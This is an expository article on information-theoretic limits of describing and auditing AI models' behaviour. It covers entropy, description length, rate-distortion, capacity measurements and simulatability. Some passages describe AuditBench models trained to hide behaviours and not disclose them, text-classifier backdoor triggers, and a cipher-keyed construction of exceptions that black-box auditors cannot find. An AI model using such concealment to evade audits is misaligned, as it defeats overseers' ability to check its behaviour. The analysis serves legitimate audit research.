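# Short descriptions of a model's behaviour and the information-theoretic limits of auditing

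## Describing and auditing a trained model: the basic notions

A trained AI model takes in a request and returns a response. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude can receive far more requests than anyone could list, so nobody can read every response. Auditors, developers and users therefore rely on short statements, such as "the model refuses to help with weapons", to summarize a model's behaviour. Information theory, the mathematics of how many binary digits a message needs, limits how short such a statement can be for a given accuracy. Statistics limits how much anyone can learn about the statement's accuracy from a given number of tests.

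People want a short description because they can read it and check it against the model. They can also hold a developer to it.

### Behaviour, descriptions and queries

A model's *behaviour* is the map from each request to the model's response. Many models generate their responses partly at random, so their behaviour maps each request to a probability distribution over responses. For example, a model might refuse a certain request with probability 0.9 and comply with probability 0.1.

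A *description* is a statement, in words or code, that lets a reader predict the model's responses. "The model is careful with dangerous topics" does not meet this definition, because two readers could draw opposite predictions from it about a question on the history of nerve gas. An *exception* is a request on which the model departs from the description. The *mismatch rate* is the share of requests, weighted by how often each occurs, on which the description predicts the wrong response. In real use, an exception that makes up 5% of the traffic adds five percentage points to this rate, and one that nobody ever types adds nothing.

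An *audit* is a procedure that queries or inspects a model to reach a stated conclusion about its behaviour with a stated chance of error. A *query* is one request and the model's response. The request includes everything the model receives, even the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and earlier turns, because these can change the response to the same question. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours trained into them, the auditor's basic tool sends a message to the model and returns the reply. The auditor can also add a system prompt or continue an earlier conversation.

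With *black-box access*, an auditor sees only the model's responses. *White-box access* adds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing a response. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used both kinds of access. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, searched for planted flaws with a single tool, a calculator that took inputs and returned the clinical model's log-odds (a predicted probability on a logarithmic scale). It had no access to the weights, files or the network. For two neural networks without a planted flaw, the researchers also ran the audit with the weights loaded. Even the black-box auditor received a number with many digits for every input, which provides much more information than a yes or no.

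### What a model does, what it should do, and how it works

Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. These *normative specifications* are easy to mistake for descriptions of how the models do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, the company's public document on intended behaviour, as partly a description and partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI explains that its models depart from the document because training can lag behind a revision or teach something nobody intended, and never covers the full range of real use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives a similar warning about its model Claude, and refers readers to the system cards, the reports that accompany each model, for where the model's behaviour differs from what was intended.

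Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations for 225 clauses of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response five times from 1 to 7, counting a median grade of 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded its own responses, scored highest of the six models tested, at 89%. A reader who took the Model Spec as a description of GPT-5 Thinking would have been wrong on roughly one test conversation in nine. Guo and Wolfe caution that the scores are not weighted by how often such situations arise, and the test conversations were mostly simple and free of tricks, so this figure is not the mismatch rate in real use.

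Specifications still help hold developers to account. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to describing the behaviour they intend, including the topics on which a model should refuse. Chan sees such a document as a baseline for spotting deviations, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. But spotting a deviation also requires knowing what the model actually does.

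An account of the *mechanism* is a third kind of statement. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a mechanistic explanation of a neural network to refer to real parts of the model, trace step by step how a cause leads to an outcome, and make predictions that could turn out false. A description only has to make such predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at seemingly valid explanations of the same model with incompatible mechanisms. Two such explanations can predict the same responses for every input even though they differ on how the model produces them.

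### Bits, entropy and code length

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Picking out one item among 1,048,576 equally likely ones takes 20 bits, because halving the set 20 times leaves a single item.

When some outcomes are likelier than others, the average amount of information is lower. *Entropy* measures it:

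H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, each with probability p(x). For a model that refuses one request in a hundred and complies with the rest, the formula gives about 0.08 bits per response, because guessing "comply" is nearly always right. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that any code that lets the reader recover every response exactly must use at least as many bits on average as the entropy, and that codes for long sequences can come arbitrarily close to this limit. A code can use less than one bit per response by recording only the positions of the rare refusals.

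*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write a description in an agreed code. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, gives the simplest way to count them. If a finite list of possible descriptions is fixed beforehand, the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries is an upper limit on the length of any one of them. A 200-bit description is then one entry in a list of 2²⁰⁰. The list has to be fixed first because otherwise someone could examine a model, declare that the single digit 1 stands for everything it does, and claim a one-bit description.

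The length of a description also depends on what the reader already has. *Conditional description length* counts only the bits still needed by a reader who has, for example, the base model the developer started from or general knowledge of AI assistants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define the conciseness of an explanation as its length in bits given a background theory, and distinguish it from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object.

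### A model small enough to write out

A simple example is a model that can receive only 2^20 (1,048,576) different requests, each described by the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the message mentions a weapon or asks for computer code. The model responds with either "comply" or "refuse", and always gives the same response to the same request.

One complete description is a lookup table that stores one bit for each request, in a fixed order, with 0 for "comply" and 1 for "refuse". The table takes 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes. It predicts every response correctly, but nobody would learn much from reading it.

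The other description is a written rule of 200 bits. At eight bits per character, that is 25 characters, the length of "Refuse malware or weapons". The rule is more than 5,000 times shorter than the table. It can be this short partly because the reader already knows English and can tell which forms describe a request for malware, so the 200 bits are a conditional description length. The other reason is that the model treats many requests alike. If the model follows the rule without exception, the rule and the table contain the same predictions. To find out whether it does, someone who has only the rule must query the model or look inside it.

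### Behaviour as a rule that predicts outputs

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, proposed a measure of how useful a rule is if it predicts only some of what a model does. They define a "behavior" as a function from inputs to some feature of the output, such as whether a language model will get stuck repeating itself. This is narrower than behaviour in the sense of the model's whole map from inputs to outputs, because it describes only one aspect of that map. They are partly motivated by wanting findings that remain useful when architectures change. They imagine a "Newformer", a future architecture that outperforms the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and shares none of its parts. Much of what researchers know about the internals of Transformers would be useless for it, but tests of outputs would still apply.

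Holtzman and colleagues value such a rule by its *mutual information* with the model's outputs:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

Here H(M) is the entropy of the model's output when the input is unknown, and H(M | B) is the entropy that remains once the rule's prediction B is known. The difference is the number of bits the prediction supplies about the output.

Mutual information and mismatch rate can rank the same rules differently, so a claim that a description is "accurate" needs to specify the measure. In the earlier example of a model that refuses one request in a hundred, a reader who has seen no prediction has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per response. A rule that is always right removes all of that uncertainty, so its mutual information with the responses is 0.08 bits. The rule "the model always complies" is right 99% of the time but has zero mutual information, because its prediction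 never varies and so can't indicate which requests the model refuses. A rule that reverses every correct prediction is always wrong but still has 0.08 bits of mutual information, because a reader who knows the predictions are reversed can flip them back.

There is a catch, which Holtzman and colleagues point out themselves. For a model without randomness, the rule with the highest mutual information is a copy of the model, and a copy explains nothing. Their remedy is to charge for length and look for the rule B that minimises

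|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule and α sets the weight of the remaining uncertainty. One natural reading of α is the number of responses that somebody wants to predict. On that reading an exact 200-bit rule for the model with 1% refusals pays for itself after about 2,500 responses, because 200 divided by 0.08 is 2,500. The lookup table of 1,048,576 bits would need some 13 million, several times the number of requests that exist.

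All these quantities depend on which requests the model receives and how often. Holtzman and colleagues call the case in which every input is equally likely the "mechanistic distribution". For a language model, this distribution consists overwhelmingly of gibberish, so a rule that does well on it has to predict the response to long strings of random characters. A rule about ordinary questions can be nearly worthless on this distribution even if it is very informative in daily use.

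### Distributions and independent draws

An auditor chooses or samples requests from a *test distribution*, and users send theirs from a *deployment distribution*. *Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It also applies to a model's responses. If a description predicts that a model refuses some request 80% of the time and the model refuses it 90% of the time, the prediction is off by 0.1.

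Requests are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each one comes from the same distribution and none affects the others, as with repeated rolls of one die. The standard guarantees for random samples assume i.i.d. draws, but real traffic often breaks this assumption, for example when a user rewords a question after every refusal.

### Four questions for an audit

An audit can estimate how often the model departs from the description. The result is a number with a margin of error, for example "on at most 1% of requests from the test distribution". *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which concerns the fairness of language models towards different groups, similarly treats auditing as narrowing the uncertainty about a chosen quantity, and distinguishes this from discovering failures. A random sample suits estimation, and the sample size needed depends on the precision wanted and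 hardly at all on the number of possible requests. The choice of quantity matters because, as the same paper warns, a model can meet a fairness criterion and still do serious harm that the criterion does not capture.

*Does the model ever depart from it?* One exception among the small model's 1,048,576 requests changes the answer from no to yes, but raises the mismatch rate by less than one in a million if all requests are equally likely. A black-box auditor with no idea where an exception might be must send every request to be certain there is none, which is feasible only for the small model, not a real one. Asking the model is also unreliable. The models in *AuditBench* were adversarially trained after acquiring their hidden behaviours, and they rarely disclose them when asked.

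An operator who knows only that a model has exceptions to its described behaviour cannot tell which requests to block. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) deals with text classifiers that may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that makes the model give an answer chosen by an attacker. Some scanners check whether the model as a whole is compromised. The method in this paper instead decides whether to accept each incoming text, using the classifier's label and the explanation it gives on request. The defender does not know the trigger, so each new text has to be judged separately.

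An auditor can check whether a service is still running the same model by comparing its responses with earlier ones, without needing a description of the model. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) is to send one prompt repeatedly, request a single token of output (a word or a piece of one), and compare the average log-probabilities that the service reports for the candidate tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does not need those probabilities. It uses prompts for which several tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, so a slight change in the model can produce a token that never appeared before. Such prompts have to be found separately for each service, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all of them.

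These tests can need few queries because the auditor can choose the prompts whose outputs are most sensitive to a change. For the same reason, a positive result is little evidence against the description, since an updated model may follow the 200-bit rule exactly as its predecessor did. The model may not even have changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which the serving software altered the outputs while the weights stayed fixed, and its own test allows for a range of legitimate configurations. A negative result also has limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the outputs of three unofficial services with those of the official models they claimed to offer. The test flagged some of them, including the supposed GPT-5 from one service. Where the test found no difference, the paper does not certify that the service was honest, because the comparison covered only the sampled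 prompts.

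## How short a description of behaviour can be

An auditor who detects that a service has swapped its model still has no description of either model. The length of such a description in bits depends mostly on how regular the model's responses are and how many wrong predictions the reader will accept.

### Exact descriptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. For the small model, this program would take the twenty answers that describe a request and return "comply" or "refuse".

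The choice of programming language has a limited effect on the length of the shortest description. A program written in one language also runs in another if an interpreter comes with it, so changing the language adds at most the length of the interpreter. This is called the invariance theorem. The interpreter's length is the same for every model, so it is negligible for a description of a billion bits but not for a 200-bit rule. Two very short descriptions are therefore comparable only if both are in the same agreed code.

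Most tables of responses have no short description, which can be proved by counting. With two possible responses to each of N = 1,048,576 requests, there are 2^N tables. Fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are shorter than N − 10 bits, and each program produces at most one table. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. Descriptions of 200 bits or fewer cover at most about 2^201 of the 2^1,048,576 tables.

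A trained model is not picked at random from these tables. Its developer already has an exact description of its behaviour, because the file of weights and the code that runs them reproduce every response, or every probability if the model samples its responses. Their combined length is therefore an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the model's behaviour. Seven billion weights, or parameters, at 16 bits each take 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. Ordinary file compression lowers the bound a little. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that zipping the weights of three language models made them 20.5% to 20.7% smaller.

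A lookup table for a real language model would take up far more than 14 gigabytes. If a request consists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible requests, each needing its own entry. The small model's table, however, takes up less space than the model itself if the model is a neural network with more than 65,536 parameters at 16 bits each.

No general method can find how much shorter than the weights file the shortest description is. Running every shorter program to see whether any reproduces the model's responses doesn't work, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which ones. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes limiting the search to programs that finish within a fixed time and memory, which makes the shortest one computable in principle. In practice, there are about 10^60 programs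 of 200 bits, far too many to try.

Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger limit in the 1970s. Suppose someone could prove, using ordinary mathematics, that the complexity of some particular table exceeds 900,000 bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first proof of such a statement, and prints the table it refers to. That program would be far shorter than 900,000 bits and would itself describe the table, which contradicts the proof. Nearly all tables of this size have a complexity above 900,000 bits, but nobody can prove this for any particular table.

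### The floor set by stored facts

A description that reproduces a model's factual answers must contain the facts, unless the reader already knows them. For example, nobody can work out from general principles when a museum opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) counts about 9 bits for a founding year, because roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025 are plausible.

Several groups have measured how many such bits a network can hold. In *Physics of Language Models* (April 2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies. They drew each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, which gave about 47.6 bits per person apart from the name. They calculated from each model's prediction errors how many of these bits it had learned, then divided by its number of parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training text,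 the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 made hardly any difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The details had to be random because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, someone who knew the facts beforehand could build them into the network's architecture and use no parameters at all. A list of possible descriptions has to be fixed in advance for the same reason.

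Later measurements vary with the setup. *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in May 2025, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using data with nothing to generalise from. In May 2026, a similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gave only 0.78 bits per parameter. In July 2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reported 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and treated this as a lower bound. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, from October 2026, still cites 2 and 3.6 as the estimates from earlier work.

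For a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter comes to between 5.5 and 25 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it comes to 14 billion bits, an eighth of the size of the 16-bit weights file. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

These are capacities, however, so they set a floor only for a model whose memory is full. For any other model, the floor is the number of bits it has actually stored, which may be much lower. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models shown each fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. The experiments also used fairly small models, up to half a billion parameters in Allen-Zhu and Li's main series, so applying their results to large commercial models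 is an extrapolation.

Li's results suggest that better training methods do not shrink this part of a description. He put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to language models. Among 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public, parameter count explained 91% of the variation in scores. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, to within measurement error, although models have improved rapidly for their size on reasoning tests. Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removed some of the evidence against a steady relation with size, so the fit may look closer than it is.

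A reader with an encyclopedia needs a much shorter description, covering only which facts the model lacks and what it answers instead. Li argues that each model has a rough cut-off, remembering facts that are common on the web and missing rarer ones. Stating the cut-off would give a short but approximate description. A description of when a model refuses requests doesn't have to include founding years.

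### Accepting some wrong predictions

A description can be shorter if the reader accepts some errors. The saving is easiest to calculate for a random table, in which a fair coin flip decides each response. Suppose all requests are equally likely and the mismatch rate may be at most D, where D is no more than one half.

A description gives one predicted table. It is good enough for every actual table that differs from the prediction on at most D × N requests, and there are at most 2^(N h(D)) of these. Here h is the binary entropy, the entropy of an event that happens with probability D:

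h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Since there are 2^N tables in all, covering every one of them takes at least 2^N / 2^(N h(D)) descriptions. To tell that many descriptions apart, a code needs at least

N(1 − h(D)) bits

At D = 5%, h(D) is about 0.286, and a random table of the small model's size needs a description of about 748,000 bits. This is only 29% shorter than the full table, and it gives 52,000 wrong predictions. A 200-bit description almost never does much better than a coin toss, which has a mismatch rate of 50%. Fewer than one random table in 2^100 has a description of that length with a mismatch rate of 49% or less.

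When a model follows the 200-bit rule on only 99% of requests, the rule alone has a mismatch rate of 1%. An exact description must also list the 10,486 exceptions. If they are scattered without any pattern, the list takes about N h(0.01) ≈ 85,000 bits, or roughly 8 bits per exception.

| Accepted mismatch rate | Random table | 200-bit rule with 1% scattered exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 bits | 85,000 bits |
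| 0.5% | 1,001,000 bits | 37,000 bits |
| 1% | 964,000 bits | 200 bits |
| 5% | 748,000 bits | 200 bits |
| 25% | 198,000 bits | 200 bits |

Exceptions that follow a pattern take far fewer bits to describe. If the model departs from the rule whenever seven particular questions out of the twenty have seven particular answers, there are 8,192 exceptions, or 0.8% of all requests. There are about 10 million such patterns, so 24 bits are enough to identify one. Describing the same number of scattered exceptions would take about 69,000 bits.

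Both columns of the table come from Shannon's *rate-distortion function*, the smallest number of bits per symbol that a code needs to keep the average error at or below a chosen level D. For fair coin tosses this function is 1 − h(D). For exceptions that occur independently with probability p, up to one half, it is h(p) − h(D) as long as D is less than p. Strictly, the function describes the limit of very long sequences. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) gives the correction for finite lengths, which is small for the small model. If each request has a 1% chance of being an exception, the number of exceptions typically varies by about 100 in either direction. A code long enough to hold the list of exceptions in 99 cases out of 100 needs about 1,600 bits more than the 85,000.

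Rate-distortion theory deals with averages over a random source, whereas an auditor has one particular model. In the 1970s Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a counterpart for single objects, the *Kolmogorov structure function*. A program of at most *k* bits can specify only some of the sets that contain the object. The function's value at *k* is the number of further bits needed to pick the object out of the smallest of these sets.

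With a budget slightly above 200 bits, a program can specify the set of all tables that depart from the rule on exactly 10,486 requests. Picking the model's table out of this set takes the remaining 85,000 bits. If the exceptions are scattered, the model has no regularities left to exploit, so each further bit in the budget saves only about one of those 85,000 bits. For a typical random table, each bit in the budget saves only about one bit from the start.

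### Which errors count

All of these lengths assume that every request is equally likely and every wrong prediction equally bad. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the small model's requests make up 90% of the traffic, and that the responses are again random. A description can list the responses to those 1,000 requests and predict "comply" for everything else. It will be wrong on about half of the remaining 10% of the traffic, a mismatch rate of 5%. It needs 1,000 bits for the responses and about 11,500 to identify the requests, compared with 748,000 bits for the same mismatch rate when all requests are equally likely.

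A worst-case standard has the opposite effect. If a model always gives the same response to the same request, each prediction is either right or wrong, so a description that has to be right on every request must be exact. Describing the model with 1% scattered exceptions then takes 85,000 bits, however rarely users send the requests that are exceptions. If the model samples its responses, a worst-case standard can allow some error. If the description must give the probability of refusal to within 0.1 for every request, for example, five values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are enough. When the probabilities follow no pattern, the description takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per request and 2.4 million bits for the whole model.

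Weighting errors by harm can shorten the description or lengthen it. Half of the small model's requests mention a weapon, and an auditor who cares only about those needs only half of the list of exceptions, about 42,000 bits. But the 200-bit rule may no longer be accurate enough to pass. Suppose a wrong prediction about a weapon request counts 100 times as much as any other. The rule's 1% mismatch rate then becomes a weighted error of about 2% if all the exceptions concern weapons, and about 0.02% if none do.

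### Sampled responses

When a model samples its responses, even a perfect description leaves some of them unpredictable. Suppose the small model refuses every request with probability 0.9. That sentence describes its behaviour completely, because behaviour here means the probabilities. The best strategy for predicting single responses is always to predict "refuse", which will be wrong 10% of the time. A longer description cannot improve on this, since the outcome of each draw is not determined until the model samples it.

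A record of the responses a model has already given takes far more bits than a description of its response probabilities. Each response has h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of entropy, so a record with one response for every possible request needs about 492,000 bits on average, even if the reader already knows the probabilities exactly. An auditor who tried to compress such a record might conclude that the model was extremely complicated, even though one number describes it. Repeating the same request many times would show that the responses are random.

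### What the reader already has

The conditional description length of a behaviour can be far below its Kolmogorov complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove two inequalities that show how far. If C is the length of the shortest program for some purpose, C(· | θ) the length when the program may also read the weights θ of a given model, and K(θ) the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights, then

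C(· | θ) ≤ C ≤ C(· | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

Access to the weights can't make the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore them. It can shorten the program by at most the length of the weights' own shortest description, since a program without access could include that description.

Fine-tuning a base model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One could describe the new model to someone who has the base model by sending the change in every weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that compresses these changes to about 1 bit per parameter, or 3 billion bits for the smallest model they used. They note that the largest dataset in their experiments takes up only 30 million bits. Someone with the base model, the dataset and the training script can repeat the training if every step is reproducible. The dataset is then a description a hundred times shorter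 than the compressed weight changes, although a reader still has to run the training to get any predictions from it.

Human readers interpret a description using general knowledge instead of weights. Nobody can measure that knowledge in bits, so how well people can predict a model's behaviour from a description in words has to be tested by experiment.

### Program length before and after post-training

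In a February 2026 study, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program must be to get good performance from a given model. They were examining the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim that a language model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. On this view, post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

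They define *task complexity* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen average score on a task. The program may use the model's weights free of charge. In the experiments it was a Python script plus whatever data or extra weights the script needed, and the standard software libraries also cost nothing. The team built programs in three ways:

- They put a compressed prompt with worked examples in front of each question.
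- They included compressed training examples, on which the script first fine-tuned the model.
- They included the weights of a trained adapter.

SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion) were tested on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following.

Very short programs greatly improved models that had only been pre-trained. Without help, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest Olmo3 model to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, a 3,992-bit program raised the translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so the shortest programs can have contained little data.

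Reaching a pre-trained model's best score could take a much longer program. SmolLM3 stopped improving on mathematics only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain. Part of this drop in length may come from the choice of tests, because both models' post-training data included training examples for the mathematics and instruction tasks. Two other tasks were run to separate out this effect.

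All these lengths are upper bounds, since there may be shorter programs that nobody has found. The 6.2 gigabytes in particular may reflect the search methods more than SmolLM3.

The study scored programs on correct answers, so it does not quite measure how short a description of a model's behaviour can be. If the score had been the share of requests on which a program's output matches a particular model's response, the task complexity at 99% would be the length of the shortest description with a 1% mismatch rate. But a program that raises a model to 72% on mathematics does not specify which 28% of the problems the model will get wrong, and a list of those problems could be much longer than the program.

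### Information absorbed during training

Fine-tuning offers another way to count bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of requests with the correct responses, or labels, and Bob has only the requests. She sends him the first label in a code based on the model's current predictions, which uses fewer bits for labels the model gives higher probability. Both then train their copies on that example and go on to the next. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her having to send the weights.

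Some of the bits that Alice sent taught the model something general, and others only recorded details of the particular examples. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the final model would still need for the same number of new examples. The result is the *excess description length*:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the code length, the number of bits needed to encode label yᵢ given request xᵢ, using the model before training on that example. The sum runs over all n examples, and L(θ*) is the final model's average code length per label on new data. An earlier measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the code length under the best possible model, which is usually unknown. Computing excess description length requires only the training log and a test set.

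Suppose a network learns the 200-bit rule, with its 1% of scattered exceptions, from 1,000 labelled requests. If encoding the labels takes 280 bits during training, and encoding each new label with the final model takes 0.08 bits, the excess description length is 280 − (1,000 × 0.08) = 200 bits. If the labels are coin tosses, encoding them takes about 1,000 bits, but each new label also takes 1 bit, so the excess is zero. The network may still have memorized all 1,000 tosses, which would count in full towards stored bits per parameter. A description that had to reproduce the network's responses to those requests would also need these bits.

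Excess description length is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Donoway and colleagues show that the rarer the inputs on which a model learns some structure, the less that structure adds to the model's average gain. A model could therefore learn a dangerous response to one request in a million with almost no effect on its excess description length.

Training that brings out an ability a model already has, which researchers call *elicitation*, needs much less information than teaching a new one. *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied excess description length to several families of models and found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of a model's best performance. So a short description of how a developer changed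 a model is no evidence that its behaviour changed only slightly.

### Compressible weights

A model's weights give some evidence of how much information it uses. If many nearby weight settings work equally well at the end of training, an approximate description of the weights is enough to specify the model's behaviour. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions, measures this with the *local learning coefficient*, λ. The volume of nearby settings whose loss (the average prediction error that training reduces) is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. When λ is smaller, this volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so more settings remain acceptable.

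Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive from this the number of bits needed for each of a model's d parameters:

b ≈ (λ / d) log₂(1/ε)

The paper illustrates the formula with two-parameter models. If both parameters affect behaviour in the ordinary way, λ is 1, and a tolerance of 1/256 requires about 8 bits in total. If one has no effect, λ is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough.

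The team then tested the idea on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer different values until the loss rose by 0.5, and estimated λ separately at many stages of training. Models with a larger λ needed more values. The relation was close to a straight line over a large range of training stages. The line explained 98% of the variation, though the team left some stages out of the fit.

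The result supports λ as a measure of how much the weights can be compressed, but it gives no minimum length for a description of behaviour. Estimates of λ depend on settings the researcher chooses, and the true value for a large language model is unknown. The tolerance was also generous. In the usual units, a rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct next tokens falls by about 40%. A model with this much extra loss may answer many requests differently from the original.

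### Short descriptions that nobody can find

A model's behaviour can have a short description that nobody can discover from the model's responses. The clearest example is a *pseudorandom function*, which a short secret key selects from a large family of functions. Without the key, nobody with feasible computing power can distinguish it from a random table by querying it.

Suppose the small model encrypts the twenty answers describing each request with AES, a standard cipher, using a 128-bit key. It complies if the first bit of the result is 0 and refuses if it is 1. The key and the cipher's code describe the model's behaviour exactly in perhaps a few thousand bits, and a reader who already has the cipher needs only the key. An auditor who doesn't know how the model works could see half of its responses and still predict the rest no better than by tossing a coin. Even an auditor with all 1,048,576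 responses would have no known way to recover the key much faster than trying every possible one, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys per second.

No one has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build them from any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, but no one has proved that such functions exist either. Cryptographers trust AES because more than twenty years of attacks have failed to break it.

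The same construction works for exceptions. A model could follow the 200-bit rule except when the first seven bits of the encrypted request are all 0, which happens for about 0.8% of requests. Someone with the key can describe these exceptions in 128 bits plus the length of the code, but anyone else has to list them one by one, which takes about 69,000 bits. So an auditor who fails to compress a model's responses can't conclude that the model has no short description, even after seeing every response.

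## How well short descriptions predict real models

A tester can check a short description of a real model by giving it to a reader, either a person or another language model. The reader uses the description to predict the model's responses to requests that weren't used to write it, and the tester compares these predictions with the actual responses.

### Counting only the reader's gain

Most people expect an AI assistant to help with a cake recipe and refuse to help build a bomb. A description that says so would score well, but its readers would have made the same predictions without it. The tester should therefore measure how well readers predict the model's behaviour with no description, and credit the description only with the improvement.

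Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, use a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the description. A gain of 1 means the description removes every error, a gain of 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative gain means the reader predicts better without it.

Suppose a reader who knows AI assistants in general, but not the small model, predicts 90% of its responses correctly. With the 200-bit rule, the reader predicts 99% correctly. The rule adds 9 of the 10 possible percentage points, so the gain is 0.9. The sentence "The model is helpful and harmless" would leave the reader at 90%, a gain of zero, although someone who saw only the accuracy might think it a good description. The gain, like conditional description length, depends on what the reader already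 knows.

### Simulators that ignore the description

Researchers often use language models as *simulators*, which predict another model's outputs from an explanation of it, because they cost less than people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that simulators can score well without using the explanation. Their simulators predicted the labels that text classifiers would give, such as the occupation a classifier would assign to a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5.

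Simulators given the task and class names, but no explanation or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct labels would need to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7, so many of those mistakes must have been ones that another language model would also make.

Explanations changed few of the predictions. For one set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the label "dentist" by the presence of terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another by the absence of terms such as "professor" and "scholarship". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, but do not claim to have shown that simulators ignore explanations altogether. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters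 and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations more.

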